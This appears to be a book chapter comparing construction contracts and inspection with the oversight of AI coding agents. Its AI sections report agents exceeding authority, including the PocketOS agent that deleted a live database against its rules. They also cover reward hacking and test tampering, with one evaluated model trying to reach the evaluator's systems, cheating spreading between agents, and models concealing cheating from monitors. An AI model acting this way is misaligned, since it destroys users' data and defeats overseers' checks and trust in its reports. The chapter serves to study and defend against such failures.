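The 93% figure doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on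 their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about the consequences.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second model takes over most approvals. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review and undo the edits. The second model checks most other actions, including shell commands, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorized. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

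Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised that share to 89.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These figures come from the company that sells the product, which also reported less favorable results. In one test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. An architect's approval of a desk doesn't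 cover moving the wall behind it, and an agent's permissions need the same limit.

### Asking for approval only when it matters

These results are a reason to ask for approval less often, but that won't be enough, because about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The prompts also have to make the consequences clear. A programmer may approve a line of database code without working out what it does, but is more likely to stop at "permanently deletes 2,140 registrations, including this month's". A dry run of the code can supply that number.

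Somebody also has to decide which actions are consequential, and agents don't seem reliable enough to do it alone. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old copies of code or rolling back a release. They turned off the approval prompts and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it identified the action, the target and the setting.

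When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. They were barely more hesitant when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. But they are a good reason for the programmer to list in advance what needs approval, as the specifications list the required submittals. For the reservations page, the list might include deleting records, emailing residents, changing who has access and publishing the site.

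A list of categories can still miss a change that looks routine. At the Hyatt, the change involved ordinary rods and nuts, but it mattered because they held up the walkways. The agent should therefore also ask whenever an apparently small change affects something other parts of the system rely on, such as the table the staff use for their monthly count.

### Putting the departures first

Section 3.12.8 suggests that an agent should begin its plan by listing how the plan departs from the instruction. Users appear to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, although they may reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong.

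A useful entry would give the instruction, the proposed departure and its effect. "Reorganizes the registrations table" is too much like Duncan's answer to the technician. The programmer could make a decision from an entry like this: "You asked me to leave the events page alone. I propose to move its 3,100 registrations into a new table, and the staff's monthly count will stop working until somebody updates it." Approval should cover only the listed departures. If the agent revises the plan, it should point out any changes the programmer didn't request, as a contractor must when it resubmits a drawing.

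An agent can list only the departures it recognizes, and it may describe them too favorably. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that reviews actions in auto mode, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In the company's tests, the reviewing model was worse at catching overreach when it saw the agent's messages and tool output. The programmer should therefore read the list of departures, and a separate check should compare the agent's commands with the original instruction.

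None of these studies tested such a list. An experiment could plant four departures in a plan and compare how many of them people find when given no list, a complete list, or a list that omits one. The incomplete list is the most important case, because someone who has just read about three disclosed departures may not look for a fourth.

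## Changes, authority and disputes while the work goes on

An agent that lists its departures from an instruction still needs somebody with the authority to accept them. A building contract names in advance who has that authority, because almost every project changes after signing. *Contract Changes*, a textbook chapter, lists three questions to settle in the contract: whether the owner may order changes alone, whether the contractor must carry them out, and whether the contractor gets paid for the extra cost. In a well-drafted contract, the answer to all three is yes.

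### Three grades of change

Article 7 of the AIA's A201 grades changes by who has to agree to them.

| Instrument | Who must agree | Price and time | Example from the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change order | Owner, contractor and architect | All three agree on any adjustment before they sign | A bicycle shelter for $18,000 and two more weeks |
| Construction change directive | Owner and architect | The parties can settle them later | A wider doorway, ordered while the framing crew is still on site |
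| Minor change | Architect alone | No effect on either | An electrical outlet moved one foot to the left |

The directive lets work continue while the parties bargain. The contractor must promptly start on the wider doorway and tell the architect whether it accepts the proposed pricing method. If it doesn't, the architect sets the price from the reasonable cost of the work, plus overhead and profit, and the contractor has to supply itemized accounts. In the meantime, the architect certifies monthly payments for whatever amount it considers justified. Either party can dispute that amount later.

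An objection about cost has the opposite effect on a minor change. If the contractor believes that moving the outlet will cost money or time, it must notify the architect and leave the outlet where it is. If it makes the change without giving notice, it loses any right to extra money or time. The architect therefore can't spend the town's money by calling an expensive change minor.

The owner's directives must also stay within the general scope of the contract. *Contract Changes* explains a similar limit in federal contracts with the example of a parking lot. The government could order a different layout, but it couldn't add a boiler house.

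### Unexpected site conditions

A fixed-price contractor ordinarily bears the risk of bad soil, as Brandeis noted in *Spearin*. Section 3.7.4 of A201 moves much of that risk to the owner. It covers hidden physical conditions that differ materially from what the contract documents indicate, and unusual ones that differ materially from what builders normally find in that kind of work.

Suppose the excavator hits an old brick foundation that isn't on any drawing. The contractor must notify the town and the architect before disturbing it, and no later than 14 days after first seeing it. The architect then investigates and may recommend a change in the price or the schedule. The notice has to come first because nobody can measure the foundation once the excavator has broken it up.

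Section 3.7.5 is stricter about human remains, archaeological sites and wetlands. The contractor must immediately stop any operation that would affect them and wait for instructions, but must continue with the rest of the work.

### Graded approval for higher-risk buildings in England

In England, a government regulator also controls changes to "higher-risk" buildings, which are mainly residential blocks at least 18 meters or seven stories high. The Building Safety Regulator approves a set of plans and other documents before construction begins. After that, the client must make sure that every proposed change to them is on record before anybody carries it out, under the 2023 regulations on these buildings. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, in the version current in February 2026, distinguish three grades:

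- A recordable change only has to go into the project's log. An example is replacing a product with another that meets the same design specification, if the approved documents specified only a class of product.
- A notifiable change, such as a new layout inside one apartment, requires the project team to tell the regulator first. It can then proceed without waiting for a reply.
- A major change, such as a different external wall or number of staircases, requires approval. Related work must stop until the regulator decides, which can take up to six weeks, or longer if the parties agree.

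The government's guidance, *Making changes to a higher-risk building project*, is less strict about replacement products than the regulations are. It describes a replacement of the same or a higher class as recordable, whereas the regulations generally make it notifiable unless the documents specified only a class. A cautious builder would follow the regulations.

At Grenfell Tower, switching from zinc to composite panels would have counted as a major change under these rules, whatever the panels' fire rating, because it altered the external wall. The builders couldn't lawfully have installed the composite panels while the approved drawings still showed zinc. A regulator might still have approved a dangerous panel, but it would have had to consider that panel specifically.

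Two smaller rules discourage applicants from hiding a weak proposal. Applicants must disclose all the advice they sought, including advice against the change. If they combine unrelated changes in one application and the regulator rejects one, it rejects them all. The main drawback is the wait, since a builder may keep a poor detail rather than wait six weeks for approval of a better one.

### Changes that nobody acknowledged

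Sometimes an owner alters the work while insisting that the contract already required it. American lawyers call this a constructive change. To be paid for one, the contractor has to prove that the work changed and that the owner's words or conduct amounted to an order rather than a suggestion.

*Contract Changes* describes a contractor that had to install telephone cable along three miles of wharves at an Army terminal. The contract didn't specify how to attach the cable. The contractor planned to strap it to the guardrails, but the government's contracting officer made the contractor run it underneath, which required 15,000 bolt holes in reinforced concrete. The contract board ruled that the government had constructively changed the contract by rejecting the contractor's method.

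The order also has to come from somebody with authority. In another case, a government "project coordinator" had a contractor attend meetings and carry out inspections that weren't in its contract. The contractor did the extra work in good faith but wasn't paid for it, because only the contracting officer could authorize changes.

A private company can give someone authority through its conduct. In a North Carolina case, a general contractor's superintendent agreed that a subcontractor could be paid for excavated rock without the engineer's measurements that the subcontract required. The superintendent had ordered extra work orally before, and the general contractor had paid for it each time. The court held that he had authority to modify the written subcontract.

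### The warehouse roof at Hill Air Force Base

A reply to an RFI can also lead to a constructive change, as it did in *Metric Construction Co., Inc. v. The United States* (2008). The Army Corps of Engineers hired Metric Construction (a different company from the Metric Constructors of the NASA lamp dispute) to build a five-acre warehouse in Utah. The Corps designed the steel frame in detail and let Metric choose the metal roof, so the frame had a design specification and the roof had a performance specification.

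The main roof beams were about 48 feet long and had an upward bow of about an inch, which the weight of the building was supposed to flatten. The manufacturer relied on the weights in the Corps' drawings, but the real weights were less than half as large, so the beams stayed bowed.

The roofer noticed that the frame rose and fell like a roller coaster, and took the Corps' project engineer, Tim Willard, up in a lift to see it. Metric then warned in RFI 173 that the frame might distort the roof panels beyond the manufacturer's limits, which it attached, and asked for guidance before installing the panels.

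The Corps answered that beams made to the industry standard "should be at the recommended tolerance level". It said that shims, thin pieces of steel for leveling, might be necessary where they weren't, and that the installer should check before putting up the panels.

Metric took this as permission to proceed. The roofer thought it told him to level the whole frame, which he didn't consider his job. Willard's accounts before and at the trial differed on whether the leveling should come before or after the panels. He hadn't checked the weights on the drawings.

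Metal panels expand and contract with the temperature, and these couldn't slide freely over the uneven frame. The joints between them wore away, and the leaks became so bad that Metric had to build a second roof over the first. Bush, the judge, found that the drawings were defective and that both the drawings and the reply had misled Metric. The parties had agreed on the total cost of the leaks, $2,100,340. She attributed 90% of it to the failed joints and 70% of those failures to the bowed beams:

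$2,100,340 × 0.9 × 0.7 = $1,323,214.20

The award was due partly to the unclear reply and partly to the wrong weights, which had caused the bow. But RFI 173 gave the Corps a chance to find the error before the roof was on. The judge observed that the Corps could have said clearly that it wouldn't investigate, or suggested that Metric investigate. A form that required Willard to classify his reply as a clarification, a minor change or a directive might also have helped, because he would have had to decide whether he was ordering anyone to level the frame.

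### Who decides, and how soon

Metric submitted its claim in March 2004 and won its judgment in January 2008. Owners and contractors can't wait that long for an answer while work is under way, so construction contracts provide for quicker decisions that a court or arbitrator can later replace.

Suppose the library's contractor wants an extra $2,500 for the electronic lock on door 14, and the town refuses. Under A201, the contractor must give notice of its claim before it installs the lock. The claim goes to the initial decision maker, who is the architect unless the agreement names somebody else. The decision maker must respond within ten days, for example by approving or rejecting the claim, requesting more information, or suggesting a compromise. If the decision maker hasn't decided within 30 days of the referral, the contractor may go on to mediation, and after that to arbitration or a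 lawsuit.

The architect can decide quickly because it already knows the building. But it may have to decide whether its own door schedule caused the problem, and the town pays the architect's fees. Parties who worry about this can name an independent person instead.

While the claim is pending, section 15.1.4 requires the contractor to keep working and the town to keep paying. Otherwise a contractor could halt a $6 million library over a $2,500 lock. The duty is harder on the contractor, which may have to finance the disputed work for months. A201 lets the contractor stop if the owner stops paying, but stopping for any other reason is risky. Spearin refused to resume work and won in the Supreme Court, but if he had lost, he would have been in breach of the contract.

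On large projects, the parties may appoint a standing dispute board at the start, often three experienced engineers or lawyers. The members read the documents, visit the site regularly and can give an informal opinion before a disagreement becomes a claim. American boards usually make recommendations. Under FIDIC's 2017 Red Book, the board has 84 days to decide, and the parties must follow its decision unless an arbitrator later overturns it.

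Figures from advocates of these boards suggest that well over 90% of the disputes referred to them never reach arbitration or court. That probably overstates what the boards achieve. Owners and contractors who agree to pay for a board may already be more cooperative, and most construction disputes settle before trial anyway. Better evidence would compare similar projects with and without boards. The comparison should also count disagreements that never became formal disputes, since a large part of a board's purpose is to keep disagreements from getting that far.

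In England, the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives either party to most construction contracts the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator has 28 days to decide, or up to 42 if the party that referred the dispute agrees. The loser has to comply at once but can reopen the dispute later in court or arbitration.

English courts will enforce an adjudicator's decision even if it is mistaken. In *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000), an adjudicator made an arithmetic error and awarded more money to a subcontractor that had already been overpaid. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision because the adjudicator had answered the right question, though wrongly. It postponed the payment only because the subcontractor was insolvent and might never have paid the money back. Enforcing mistaken decisions is tolerable as long as they can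 be reversed later.

### UnderSpecBench: when agents go beyond the instruction

An AI agent exceeds its authority if it changes something the user didn't ask it to change, or does more than the task requires. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read wider permission into routine instructions. UnderSpecBench, the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, tests which omissions from an instruction lead agents to exceed their authority. Agents often changed the wrong thing in its tests.

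Its 69 families of tasks come from documented incidents, security flaws and the known behavior of software tools. The instructions vary in three respects:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- The target also has four, from an exact name to something like "the old one".
- Reach has two, a contained system and a shared or live one.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action are the same in every version of a task. A program compares the system before and after each run and counts the run as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

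The table shows results for the five combinations of agent product and model. All figures are percentages of runs, except in the fourth column, which counts only runs in which the agent acted.

| Product and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped when it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
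| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |

The paper's abstract presents the fourth column's range as a share of all runs, but the actual share of all runs is lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%. The difference matters most for DeepSeek-v4. When it acted, it overstepped at about the same rate as the other models, but it acted in 83% of runs, so its overall rate was higher.

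Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with only 8.6% with the vaguest wording. Making the intent vaguer reduced safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Even when the target was named exactly, agents went further than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, for example by using too broad a command.

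Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones, and were about equally accurate on both. Acting about as often on live systems is partly reasonable, since an agent with a clear instruction for a live system should usually carry it out. But the comparison averages over clear and vague instructions, so it doesn't show how often agents acted in the most dangerous case, when the target was unclear and the system was live.

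The kind of task mattered more than the stated reach. Agents went too far in 59.8% of runs on tasks that controlled deployments and traffic, and in 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring. On the other seven kinds of task, such as deleting old files, the rate was at most 37.6%. Changing a shared routing rule can affect every service that uses it, even if the user mentioned only one.

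In the benchmark, agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not when more was at stake. A missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the possible targets. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it a specific tool for asking. The benchmark used fairly small or older models working unsupervised, so its results don't predict how current products will behave.

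### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and found the access token it needed in an unrelated file.

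PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. Crane didn't know that it also allowed every other operation, including deletion, at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but the volume held the live data. The agent deleted it with a single command in nine seconds, without being asked for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining backup was three months old.

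The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company later recovered the data.

The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. Its answer isn't strong evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. The command itself is better evidence. Crane had reasons to blame Cursor and Railway, since his customers were suffering and he had already contacted lawyers, but his account includes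 unflattering facts about his own company, such as the token left in a file.

### What graded authority and a fast decision would have changed

The mismatched credentials were like an unexpected site condition. A rule like section 3.7.4 would have required the agent to report them before disturbing anything, and one like section 3.7.5 would have required it to stop only the affected part of the task and continue the rest.

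The English grades would be easy to adapt for the agent building the library's reservations page. The agent could record a renamed file in a log, tell the programmer about a new limit on reservation length and proceed, and wait for approval before deleting anything. Past approvals shouldn't widen the agent's authority the way they widened the superintendent's in North Carolina. Even if the programmer has approved five deletions, the agent should still wait for approval before making a sixth.

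Written grades alone might not have saved PocketOS, because the agent had already ignored a written rule. In construction, an order from somebody without authority usually doesn't bind the owner. *Contract Changes* describes a Postal Service inspector who relaxed some specifications without authority, and the Postal Service could still insist on the originals. But a deletion takes effect whether or not anyone authorized it, so the limit has to apply to the token as well. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent's command would have returned an error.

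A fast decision maker could have helped at PocketOS only if the agent had asked. Quick replies could make asking more worthwhile, though, because the agent would spend less time waiting. A fast decision maker would also suit the most harmful omission in UnderSpecBench, since a question like "which of these three volumes?" takes seconds to answer.

Quick decisions are safest when they can be undone. If an adjudicator decides wrongly, the winner can repay the money, but nobody can restore a deleted table without a copy. Before deciding whether the agent may delete last year's registrations, the programmer could have a backup saved somewhere the agent's token can't reach. A wrong decision would then mean an hour of repair work instead of the loss of a year of records.

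## Inspection, testing and acceptance

Because the town has left the construction methods for its library to the contractor, it has to check the results. Mistakes are cheap to correct only if somebody notices them in time, so the town relies on site visits, tests and a formal inspection before handover. It also keeps some rights for years afterwards.

### Site visits

Under the AIA's A201, the architect visits the site at intervals that suit the stage of construction, to become generally familiar with the progress and quality of the work. They don't have to inspect it exhaustively or continuously. An architect who spends three hours on site each week sees at most 7.5% of a 40-hour week.

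The contractor's superintendent must supervise the work continuously, and the contractor must inspect each part before building on it. The architect can reject work that doesn't conform to the contract and must tell the owner about any defects it observes, but the contractor remains responsible for those the architect misses. If the owner wants closer oversight, the owner and architect can agree to station a project representative on site.

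### Tests, and opening up finished work

The specifications name most tests in advance, so bidders can include the cost in their prices. For the library's foundations, they might require a laboratory to crush sample cylinders of the concrete. The contractor normally hires an independent laboratory acceptable to the town, pays for the tests, and tells the architect when they will take place. If the town asks for an extra test later, the town pays for it if the work passes. If the work fails, the contractor pays for the test, any repeat tests and the architect's additional time.

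Some work soon disappears behind other work. Suppose the plumber installs pipes in a restroom wall, the tiler covers them, and the architect then wants to see them. Who pays for opening and closing the wall depends on what the contractor knew beforehand:

| Before the tiler covered the pipes | If the pipes are sound | If the pipes are defective |
|---|---|---|
| The architect had asked to see them, or the contract required an inspection | The contractor pays | The contractor pays |
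| Nobody had asked | The town pays | The contractor pays |

Asking in advance therefore costs the town almost nothing, while asking late could cost it thousands of dollars. Many specifications list "hold points", where the contractor must stop until somebody has inspected the work.

### Substantial completion and the years afterwards

When the contractor thinks the town can use the library, it gives the architect a list of what remains to be finished or corrected, often called a punch list. The architect then inspects the work. A scratched door can stay on the list, but if the fire alarm doesn't work, the contractor must repair it before the architect certifies substantial completion. The certificate sets a deadline for the remaining items, and warranties normally start on the date of substantial completion. The contractor must still complete any required work left off the list, and the town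 doesn't accept faulty work merely by moving in. The town can choose to keep work that doesn't meet the contract's requirements in exchange for a lower price.

For one year after substantial completion, the contractor must correct any nonconforming work the town reports, and repairs don't restart that year. If the town finds a leak during that year and hires another plumber without giving the contractor a chance to fix it, the town loses its right to require the correction and to claim for breach of warranty.

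A201 states that this one-year period limits only the contractor's duty to return and correct work, though owners sometimes mistake it for the full length of the contractor's responsibility. The town can still claim damages for nonconforming work it discovers in the fourth year, if the law allows claims that late, although it may have to pay for the repair first. A201 allows no claims more than ten years after substantial completion.

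The longer period matters most for latent defects, which a reasonable inspection wouldn't reveal. If the mason left out half of the metal ties that hold the library's brick facing to the wall behind it, the facing might look sound until it begins to bulge six years later. The long-standing federal inspection clause, FAR 52.246-12, makes the government's acceptance final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and warranty rights. The government can therefore lose its claim if its inspector overlooks an obvious defect, whereas A201 is less strict toward the owner.

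### Commissioning: checking the building against what the owner needed

All of these checks compare the building with the contract documents, which may themselves be wrong. Commissioning compares it with the owner's project requirements, which describe how the whole building must perform. In the process described by ASHRAE, a society of heating and air conditioning engineers, the owner writes these requirements first. The town might write that the reading room must stay below 75°F with 80 people in it on a July afternoon. The designers then record how their design is supposed to meet the requirements in a separate document called the basis of design.

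A commissioning provider, preferably independent of the designers and the contractor, compares the design with the owner's requirements and later tests the finished systems together. For example, it might cut the power to see whether the emergency lights come on and the exit doors still open. Some tests have to wait for hot or cold weather.

Suppose the air conditioning delivers the airflow on the drawings, so it passes the contractor's test. In July the room reaches 81°F because the engineer assumed 40 people instead of 80. The system meets the contract but not the owner's temperature requirement. Commissioning reveals the problem but doesn't make the contractor pay for it. Under *Spearin*, the town would have to seek compensation from its designers, unless it had also put the temperature requirement in the construction contract.

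### Jacob & Youngs v. Kent

Conversely, a contractor can breach the contract and still deliver a building that serves the owner just as well. The best-known American case is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921). Jacob & Youngs built a country house for Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. According to Whitney's case brief, the specifications called for wrought iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". Kent moved in after work ended in June 1914, and the following March he learned that some of the pipe had come from other factories.

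By then, most of the pipe was inside the walls. Replacing it meant demolishing substantial parts of the finished house, as Casebriefsco's *Jacob & Young v. Kent* explains. The architect told the builder to do the work again. The builder refused and sued for the unpaid balance of $3,483.46.

Quimbee's *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* attributes the mistake to a subcontractor's inattention. The builder tried to prove that the pipe was as good as Reading pipe, but the trial court excluded this evidence and Kent won. An appellate court ordered a new trial. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, then ruled for the builder four to three.

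Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that an owner can claim compensation for a trivial and innocent departure but cannot withhold the whole balance. The compensation is usually the cost of putting the work right. But when that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, the owner gets only the difference in value, which here was "either nominal or nothing". Cardozo compared the pipe to a foundation built of New Hampshire granite where the specifications called for Vermont granite of the same quality. To decide whether a departure is trivial, a court should consider the purpose of the requirement, the excuse for departing from it, and how harsh it would be to enforce. A builder who deliberately departs from the contract gets no such leniency.

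Judge Chester McLaughlin, dissenting, considered the mistake gross neglect. The house needed between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe. The builder's superintendent and the plumbing foreman had checked the first delivery of about 1,000 feet and found that it was Reading pipe. The foreman then ordered more without naming the manufacturer, and nobody examined it. McLaughlin also thought that Kent was entitled to the pipe he had contracted for, even if he wanted it on a whim.

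The majority's rule avoids tearing down good walls to replace good pipe. But it gives a careless builder little reason to check the brand, since the mistake costs the builder almost nothing, and the dissent is persuasive on that point.

### Making a detail binding

Whether a departure matters depends on why the owner asked for the detail. Suppose the library's specifications name a brand of lock. If the architect chose it only for its strength, an equally strong lock does no harm. But if every other town building uses that brand so that the fire department can carry one master key, even a stronger lock of another brand is a problem, because the fire department would need a second key. The contractor can't tell from the brand name alone which of these is true.

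Cardozo's opinion lets the parties make payment conditional on exact compliance with any term, provided they say so clearly. A general clause may not be enough. When Kent asked the court to reconsider, it replied that it hadn't overlooked the specification requiring the builder to replace defective work, and that Kent's remedy was still limited to damages. The town should therefore name the lock, explain the master key, and make the brand an express condition of payment for the doors. It should also have somebody check the locks when they arrive, because exchanging a lock still in its box costs very little.

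An owner can also directly describe the quality it wants. In *J. C. Penney Company v. Davis & Davis*, a case in the National Academies guide, the contract required sheet metal work to be "true to line", without buckling or creases. The contractor admitted that its work fell short but argued that nobody could meet the standard. The court held that the owner could refuse the work because the parties had negotiated the specification at arm's length. A crease in visible metal is itself the harm the owner wanted to avoid, unlike the brand of a hidden pipe.

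Cardozo's leniency suits an AI agent less well. If the programmer specifies one calendar package for the reservations page and the agent uses another, the agent can usually correct this in minutes, so enforcing the instruction isn't harsh. Enforcing it becomes harsh once the page is live and holds thousands of reservations.

### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

Programmers often define "done" as passing a set of automated tests. Suppose one test tries to reserve Room A twice for 3 p.m. on March 9 and passes only if the booking page refuses the second request. An agent could pass by writing code that refuses that one request and no others, or by editing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often hard-code solutions to tests or exploit the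 tests themselves.

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Tampering with the scorer and crossing a forbidden boundary also count as cheating.

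The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large to be chance, but differences of a few points mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A programmer choosing a model should therefore look at the results for each kind of task. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

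The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed cheating in a more specialized setting, where models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to break the rules in some runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempted cheating under AISI's own definition, so they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter.

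In one AISI run, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. A contractor who can't meet a requirement can send a request for information (RFI). An agent needs a similar option, so the programmer should tell it that "this can't be done as specified" is an acceptable result.

### How cheating spreads between agents

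*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

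Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A programmer whose agents share their work should therefore remove a rejected cheat from the record as well as marking it wrong.

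Such sharing has already caused trouble outside an experiment on cheating. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

### Hidden tests, samples and inspection along the way

An agent can't write code just to pass a particular test if it can't see or edit that test. For the reservations page, a hidden test could send 50 simultaneous requests for each of several rooms and check that only one request per room succeeds. The requirement should stay visible, because hiding it too would mostly test whether the agent can guess. Similarly, in concrete testing, the contractor knows how strong the concrete must be but shouldn't choose which truckload the laboratory samples.

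Sampling means checking some of the work closely. Its value depends on how common the fault is and whether the sample is random. If three-fifths of Kent's pipe came from other manufacturers, as McLaughlin's figures suggest, checking five random lengths would have exposed the problem about 99% of the time:

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

The first delivery was a much larger sample, but it contained only the right pipe. A programmer who carefully reviews an agent's first few changes and then stops makes the same mistake. Rare faults require much larger samples. If an agent cheats on 4% of its tasks, the programmer has to examine 74 random tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one on which it cheated.

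Inspecting intermediate work can reveal what a test or a sample of finished pages would miss. In Gray Swan's example, a test of free disk space would have passed, but anyone reading the agent's commands would have seen whose file it deleted. AISI uses a second model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and people review transcripts before it publishes capability results. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported from older test records. Both warn that their methods can miss cases.

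The agent's own account is a poor substitute for inspecting the work. The models AISI tested didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. MIRI cites a study in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so the reasoning is still worth reading, but reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence that none occurred. The programmer should check commands and changed files first, and set hold points before steps that would hide or destroy the evidence, such as deleting the old reservations table.

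Without such checks, much cheating probably goes unnoticed. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions but only 45 as test tampering. Destructive actions may be more common, but they are also easier to notice. A user sees immediately that a folder is missing but can easily miss a faked test, which is hidden like a latent defect in a building.

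### Is a performance specification only as good as its test?

When a specification states only a result, somebody still has to check it, and this objection is more serious when the agent may cheat. Anything the test leaves out becomes optional in practice. A better test leaves out less, but a capable agent may find whatever gaps remain.

Commissioning partly solves this problem, because the owner's requirements exist separately from any test. The overheated reading room passed its airflow test, but it exceeded the written limit of 75°F, which showed that the airflow figure was wrong. Before anyone designs the page or its tests, the programmer could likewise write, "A resident who receives a confirmation will find the room free." Anyone can then ask whether a test checks that. The agent should also see the statement, with an instruction that passing the tests is evidence of meeting the requirement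 but doesn't replace meeting it.

It isn't clear how much such an instruction would reduce cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a benchmark well suited to testing this. It plants shortcuts in realistic programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The researchers vary how much they tell the agent about the shortcut in the prompt, which lets them study whether a warning also prevents kinds of cheating it doesn't mention.

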